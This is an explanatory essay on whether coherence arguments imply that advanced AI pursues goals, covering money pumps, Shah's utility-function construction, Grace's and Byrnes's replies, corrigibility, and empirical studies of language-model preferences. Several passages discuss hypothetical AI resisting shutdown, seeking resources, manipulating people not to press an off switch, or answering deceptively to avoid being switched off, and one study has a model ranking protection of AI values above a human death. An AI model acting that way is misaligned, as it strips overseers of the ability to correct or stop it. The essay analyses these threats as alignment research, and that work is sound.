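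In the example with the switch, the agent pays a penny to move from A to B, as before. When the coin lands tails, an agent that considered only what can still happen would pay to move back. This agent leaves the switch at B, as it planned. It has spent one penny on the gamble it preferred from the start, which is not a loss by its own preferences. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in 1990.

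The post originally offered a second solution, called sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts that it will change its mind and plans around that. Thornley objected in the comments that such an agent can still pay for something it could have had for free. For example, if the switch starts at B, the agent might pay a penny to lock it there because it expects to prefer a different setting later. The post now acknowledges that this objection is correct.

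Thornley also cites Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. Once the coin has landed tails, either the agent still prefers the certain million and acts against its own preference, or its preferences have changed and the original ones remain undefended. The post replies that the agent's preference was always about the whole plan and never changed. Hammond's theorem doesn't settle whether to judge the agent by its ranking of plans or by its ranking of what is left after the coin lands. The objection doesn't apply to Thornley's own rule, because an agent with a gap never prefers A-minus to B. His case against completeness is therefore stronger than the post's case against independence.

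One could also deny that Allais's preferences violate independence. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be much more disappointing than getting nothing when you expected nothing. If so, Thornley says, these are two different outcomes, and a utility function can give them different numbers. The post answers that if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, no behaviour could count against the axiom.

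### Evidence from language models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems have preferences that fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They then fitted a bell curve of possible utilities to each outcome. The further apart two curves' means are relative to their spreads, the more reliably the model should pick the outcome with the higher mean.

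These curves predicted choices better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the pizzas. The researchers also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

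The results on cycles and lotteries are what we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but the test of completeness is weaker. It measures how decisively a model chooses, and a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. A utility model can also fit the choices well when there is such a gap. If A and A-minus have mean utilities of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and B has a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 5, the fitted model picks A over A-minus 99% of the time, A over B 54% of the time and A-minus over B 46% of the time. An agent with Thornley's preferences would behave in close to the same way if it chose at random whenever it had no preference.

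*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four VNM axioms and found that models complied more when they reasoned before answering. For continuity and independence, however, the researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain. Those tests therefore show whether a model can apply a goal consistently, not whether its own preferences satisfy those axioms.

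*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a test in which twelve models chose between investments with different average returns and risks. Their rankings were almost perfectly transitive, so a simple money pump would rarely work on them. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when the option was moved within the list or when a plainly worse third option was added. These changes mattered only when the model was close to indifferent.

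Larger changes appear when the model is doing a different task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the utility measurements on five models with 50 outcomes, asking the questions either plainly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none when asked plainly.

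If a model's ranking of options reverses between tasks, someone who could switch it between them might charge it for a trade each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern does not fit the idea that models acquire a single stable utility function as they become more capable.

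*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures sure losses directly. On 100 occasions, the researchers put 14 related questions about a stock's next move to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, then looked for combinations of bets that would profit from its answers whatever happened. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2% of the money staked, and on six occasions it was at least 1%. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.005%. These losses are small, but they come from inconsistent probabilities, which a test of preferences between outcomes would miss.

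Even a consistent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then told the models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 77%, so they were able to do better work. The models did take the sponsor's offer into account, because when the prize would go to a harmful cause, their work won only about 40% of comparisons against work done with no sponsor.

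## Whether maximising expected utility means pursuing goals

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximising expected utility doesn't imply gathering resources or resisting shutdown, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. If he is right, we couldn't conclude that an advanced AI will do these things even if Thornley is wrong and every such AI must end up maximising expected utility. Alignment writers usually predict that an AI that maximises expected utility will do both, because both help with almost any goal. Their prediction is about goal-directed behaviour, which has no agreed formal definition but involves steering towards some future outcome and adapting when something obstructs it.

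### Shah's construction

Shah starts with an agent's policy, which fixes what it does after every possible history. A history is the whole sequence of states, observations and actions so far. For any policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches left, right, right. Its utility function begins like this:

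| History so far | Utility of twitching left | Utility of twitching right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | 1 |
| Left, right | 0 | 1 |

The robot scores 1 at every step, for a total of 3. Any other three twitches include at least one that scores 0, so they total at most 2. Chance makes no difference, because the policy earns 1 at each step whatever has happened before. The robot therefore maximises expected utility.

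Shah assumed that the robot never stops. If the robot can affect how long it runs, the construction needs a small repair. Suppose the policy calls for a left twitch first, but that makes the robot break after three steps, while a right twitch lets it run for ten. By twitching right, the robot could give up 1 on the first step and then collect 9. To prevent this, we can award 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy.

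None of this means that the robot wants to twitch. A commenter worried that a twitching agent might seize resources to keep itself from breaking down. Shah agreed that an agent trying to maximise its twitching could be dangerous, but his robot can be just motors wired to a random number generator. If it breaks, we can fit a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking at that exact moment. Another commenter called this a "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the story of a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

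Assuming that the agent is intelligent doesn't show that it pursues goals either. In principle, a machine could contain an excellent model of the world that never affects what it does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but says that this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theorem.

He also gives a shorter argument. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a world without chance, where it can predict everything. In that world, the VNM axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes, and it would be very odd if transitivity alone implied that an AI would take over.

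### World-states and histories

Any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility if utility can depend on whole histories. This is no longer true if utility depends only on world-states, meaning the world at one moment.

Suppose the robot's arm starts in the middle, and each twitch puts it on the left or the right. The robot gets utility *l* for each step the arm spends on the left and *r* for each step on the right, and every change of position costs *c* in battery charge. Left, right, right is then worth *l* + 2*r* − 2*c*. Going right and staying there is worth 3*r* − *c*, and going left and staying there is worth 3*l* − *c*. For the twitching to be at least as good as both, we need

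*l* − *r* ≥ *c* and 2(*r* − *l*) ≥ *c*.

If *c* is above zero, the first condition requires the left to be better and the second requires the right to be better. No values satisfy both, so the robot is wasting charge. But if utility can range over histories, we can add a bonus for the exact sequence left, right, right, and the robot no longer counts as wasting charge.

With the same change, the restaurant customer who pays to swap pizzas in a circle need not be irrational. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) points out that Yudkowsky's example assumes the customer cares about which pizza they end up with. A customer who enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back has paid a small amount for something they enjoy.

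Restricting utility to world-states may not restore the argument. A world-state can include a record of past actions, such as a log file, and a preference about the log is then a preference about the history. Shah therefore doubts that the restriction helps unless the states are coarse enough to record only the features people care about. He also sees no reason to assume in advance that an AI's preferences would be limited to those features.

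Philosophers had already run into this problem under the name of fine individuation, which means counting outcomes as different whenever they differ in any detail. Shah later said that *Rational preference*, by the philosopher James Dreier, contains nearly all the technical content of his own argument. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. This looks like a cycle, but Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are available at different times and alongside different alternatives, so the person may not regard them as the same thing. No sequence of choices can therefore prove that the preferences are intransitive. Dreier proposes asking people whether they were drawing such distinctions.

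Philosophers call the ethical version of this consequentialising. For example, the rule that one must never break a promise seems to conflict with ethical consequentialism, but we can count "I broke a promise" as part of the outcome and rank every outcome containing it below every outcome without it. Following the rule then means bringing about the best outcome. If the rule also forbids me to break one promise to stop five other people breaking theirs, my ranking has to count my one broken promise as worse than their five. Some consequentialists insist that everyone must use the same ranking, which rules this out. Without some restriction on the ranking, we can infer as little about what a theory requires from its being called consequentialist as we can about what the robot will do from its being called a maximiser.

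### What Shah does not claim

Shah thinks people may well build goal-directed AI, but he objects to deriving this from the mathematics alone. He expects that an AI with an explicitly programmed utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that programmers can write down has to be fairly simple. Since 2018 he has also become more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, because he now thinks it more likely that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding its results, could produce very capable AI.

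One reviewer of Shah's post thought he was attacking a claim that Yudkowsky hadn't made. The reviewer took coherence arguments to show that *if* an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah accepts this conditional claim, and it fits the texts. Omohundro, for example, begins by defining an AI as a system with goals. But Shah says that he and other readers came away from Yudkowsky's essays and talks with the stronger claim.

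Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, concedes that every object maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the object actually causes, but argues that if it is a *good idea* to model something as an expected utility maximiser, it will seem goal-directed to you. This is plausible, because "it wants to win" is a short description that lets you predict a chess program's moves before you see them, whereas the robot's utility function is just a list of its twitches. Predicting that an expected utility maximiser will seem goal-directed therefore depends on its utility function being simple, which the VNM theorem doesn't require.

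### Grace's pressure towards goals

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) grants that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. Her argument depends on distinguishing an agent's behaviour from its internal preferences.

She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, an observer might be able to describe an agent's behaviour as coherent even though its preferences conflict and the conflict gives it a reason to change.

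Her more practical example is an assistant program that offers to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to $7 for extra morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 and can't attend the classes. The program might prefer that exact sequence of actions. But if it simply prefers you to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs these inconsistently, it is wasting your money. It could correct itself, its developers could correct it, or it could lose out to a competitor that wastes less.

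Grace guesses that such corrections produce an agent that resembles the old one but wastes less, so it pushes harder towards what it already wanted. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a strong desire for one particular sequence of trades.

She says she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and observes that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that the argument may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences.

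A commenter objected that nobody can yet say what an internal preference is. In a footnote, Grace suggests looking at whether something tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across many circumstances, but this again defines preference by behaviour. The commenter compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character. Health points have some connection with real health, but a doctor who designed an artificial liver to maximise its health points would make no progress.

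Shah and Grace ended up with similar views. Shah agreed that Grace's argument makes sense for an agent that already has goals in a weak sense, but doubted the step from being intelligent to having any goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which Grace wrote to summarise the debate, accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. How much the pressure Grace describes matters for real AI therefore depends on whether training gives systems goals to begin with.

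### Training on outcomes

In a recent comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky says that maximising expected utility does mean pursuing goals. When developers train an AI by grading later outcomes, they give lower grades to strategies that go round in circles. An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but he argues that training would remove it. He says animals likewise mostly act as if they rank what they want, because evolution selected against those that wasted energy.

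Byrnes replied that this is a good argument and that it supplies the premise Shah said was missing. He splits the case for danger into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason yet to be given. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. Yudkowsky's comment gives a reason for the first part, but that reason is a prediction about how developers will train AI. Byrnes strongly expects by default that powerful future AI will care almost entirely about outcomes. He still thinks the gap matters, because it leaves researchers some room to build AI that doesn't.

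Byrnes illustrates the gap with a pretend stock market in a school. The students don't care about ending the lesson with fake money and want the prices to show funny numbers such as 666, so they leave easy profits everywhere. Another commenter answered that those students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to the players who trade coherently. That seems right for a market with real competition, but it supports Byrnes's point, since it is competition that drives the students out.

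Some of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. One participant uses "coherence arguments" for the whole family of arguments, including those about training, while Byrnes uses the term only for arguments about what follows once an agent cares about outcomes.

Mathematical work on power-seeking also adds a premise. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assume that extra resources would let the agent get strictly more utility, which isn't true of the twitching robot. Alex Turner gives each state a random reward and shows that, for most such reward functions, a far-sighted optimal agent tends to steer towards futures that keep more final states within reach. The robot is an exception because its reward function is unusual. Turner acknowledges the possible objection that developers don't choose rewards at random, but he thinks this matters little.

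Training on outcomes also doesn't determine how much of the world an agent's goals cover. Superhuman chess programs choose moves in order to win, but none is known to have shut down other programs on the computer to get more memory. In the discussion under Shah's post, one commenter described how this might happen by accident. A chess program that learns how widely to search could use up all the memory, and the operating system might close other programs to free some. The chess program would then play better and learn to use up the memory again, without needing any information about the other programs.

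### Does useful AI have to plan?

A separate argument for expecting goal-directed AI starts from what people want AI to do. The reviewer mentioned earlier thinks that protecting the world from dangerous AI would take long, sophisticated plans, and that the ability to produce them is goal-directed "almost by definition". On this view, the work requires consequentialist cognition, which means choosing actions by their predicted results.

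Shah's counterexample is Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to gain power. The reviewer replied that Google Maps works only within a map that people gave it. A general AI would have to build its own model of the world, and with a good enough model it would find that gaining resources is useful. Shah also suggested that an AI could produce plans for humans to carry out. But the reviewer argued that if people follow a plan blindly because they can't understand it, they become an extension of the AI, and if they can understand it, they may as well let the AI carry it out. The argument makes planning ability look hard to avoid, but it doesn't show that the planner must care only about the outcomes of its plans.

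Byrnes thinks an agent can combine preferences about future states with preferences of other kinds. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he aims for what alignment researchers call a corrigible AI, which lets people switch it off or change its goals, repairs its off switch if it breaks, and doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it. He sketches a paperclip maximiser that scores each plan on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI combines the two scores, perhaps by a weighted average, and picks the plan with the best combined score.

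The second score reflects a preference about the whole course of events, because it requires humans to remain in control throughout. "Going to the football game" is similar, since it covers the journey and the match as well as the result. An AI that wanted only for humans to be in control eventually could disempower them now and restore them much later. Byrnes notes that humans have preferences about both final outcomes and courses of events, and have still invented rocket engines.

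Such an AI can forecast and plan as well as an ordinary paperclip maximiser, and also maximises a utility function over histories. It should reject a plan to make itself less corrigible, because that plan would do badly on the second score. Byrnes accepts that it would make fewer paperclips than an AI whose only goal was to make them.

Byrnes's critics focus on how to combine the scores. Suppose a takeover plan scores 1 for paperclips and 0 for control, while a modest plan scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the modest plan wins by 0.65 to 0.5. If paperclips get 70% of the weight, the takeover plan wins by 0.7 to 0.55. One commenter asked whether any weighting would keep the AI both safe and useful, and complained that Byrnes hadn't stated his proposal mathematically. Another showed how a natural preference about the off switch can go wrong. If you would rather not need the switch, but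 want it to work when you press it, an AI with the same preferences has a reason to manipulate you into not pressing it.

Byrnes replied that he didn't have a finished plan and was rebutting an argument that this research is doomed. He has since become somewhat more sceptical of the approach. But the sketch doesn't need to be safe to be a counterexample to the claim that a capable planner must care only about future states.

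### What Yudkowsky means

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to have preferences purely about the future, and traced many of Yudkowsky's other views to this expectation, including that corrigibility is "anti-natural". A commenter on the post replied that Yudkowsky never states this expectation in the passages Byrnes links to, and might well accept a mixture of preferences about the future and other preferences.

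There is evidence for the commenter's view in Yudkowsky's writing. He usually makes clear what the agent in each example cares about, and he allows that someone could value the feeling of certainty while deciding. Another participant argued that Yudkowsky's utility functions cover the whole history of the universe, so an agent could want diamonds in one age and paperclips in the next. Under Byrnes's definition, this still counts as caring about future states, because the definition allows several future dates to matter.

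Byrnes remained unconvinced, but added a caveat to his post asking why *someone* might expect pure consequentialism. He suspects that Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked directly which preferences a utility function can represent, but hasn't applied that answer to his arguments about dangerous AI. The commenter was more sympathetic to another argument Byrnes discusses, that an AI with mixed preferences would become purely consequentialist as it reflected on itself. That argument is about how minds develop, so quotations from Yudkowsky can't settle it.

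### The "Hot Mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal. They ran each question or task at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers vary. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

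The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, they also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were much more scattered, although about as accurate.

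Larger Qwen3 models were less scattered on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the scatter, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

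Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. However, they add that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the model improves.

This measure has little to do with coherence in Yudkowsky's sense. A model that always made the same circular choices between pizzas would have no variance, but anyone could money-pump it. The measure can also rise as a model gets better. If a model passes a software task's single test in a fraction *p* of its runs, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. A model that improves from passing one run in ten to passing nine in ten therefore goes from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers note that a model can have fewer errors and higher error-incoherence.

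The LessWrong user RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), accuses the researchers of switching between their technical definition of "incoherence" and its ordinary meaning. One of the researchers conceded in the comments that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) objects that something unrelated to the models could also explain the results. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), the single score combines failures with different causes and remedies. The experiments are reasonable evidence that these models' mistakes become less repeatable on long tasks, but weak evidence about whether a more capable AI would pursue a goal, because an agent can try many routes to the same end.

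The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, AI models, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. One of the prompts for judging coherence was how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function. If Shah's construction is taken literally, every entity's behaviour can be explained perfectly in this way.

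Testing for consequentialism in the ethical sense requires different questions. Researchers can ask a model whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and score the answer as consequentialist or rule-based. The score shows only which moral theory the model's answers fit. A model that always chose to save the five could still be unable to plan a journey, and a paperclip maximiser could give whichever answer made people less likely to switch it off.
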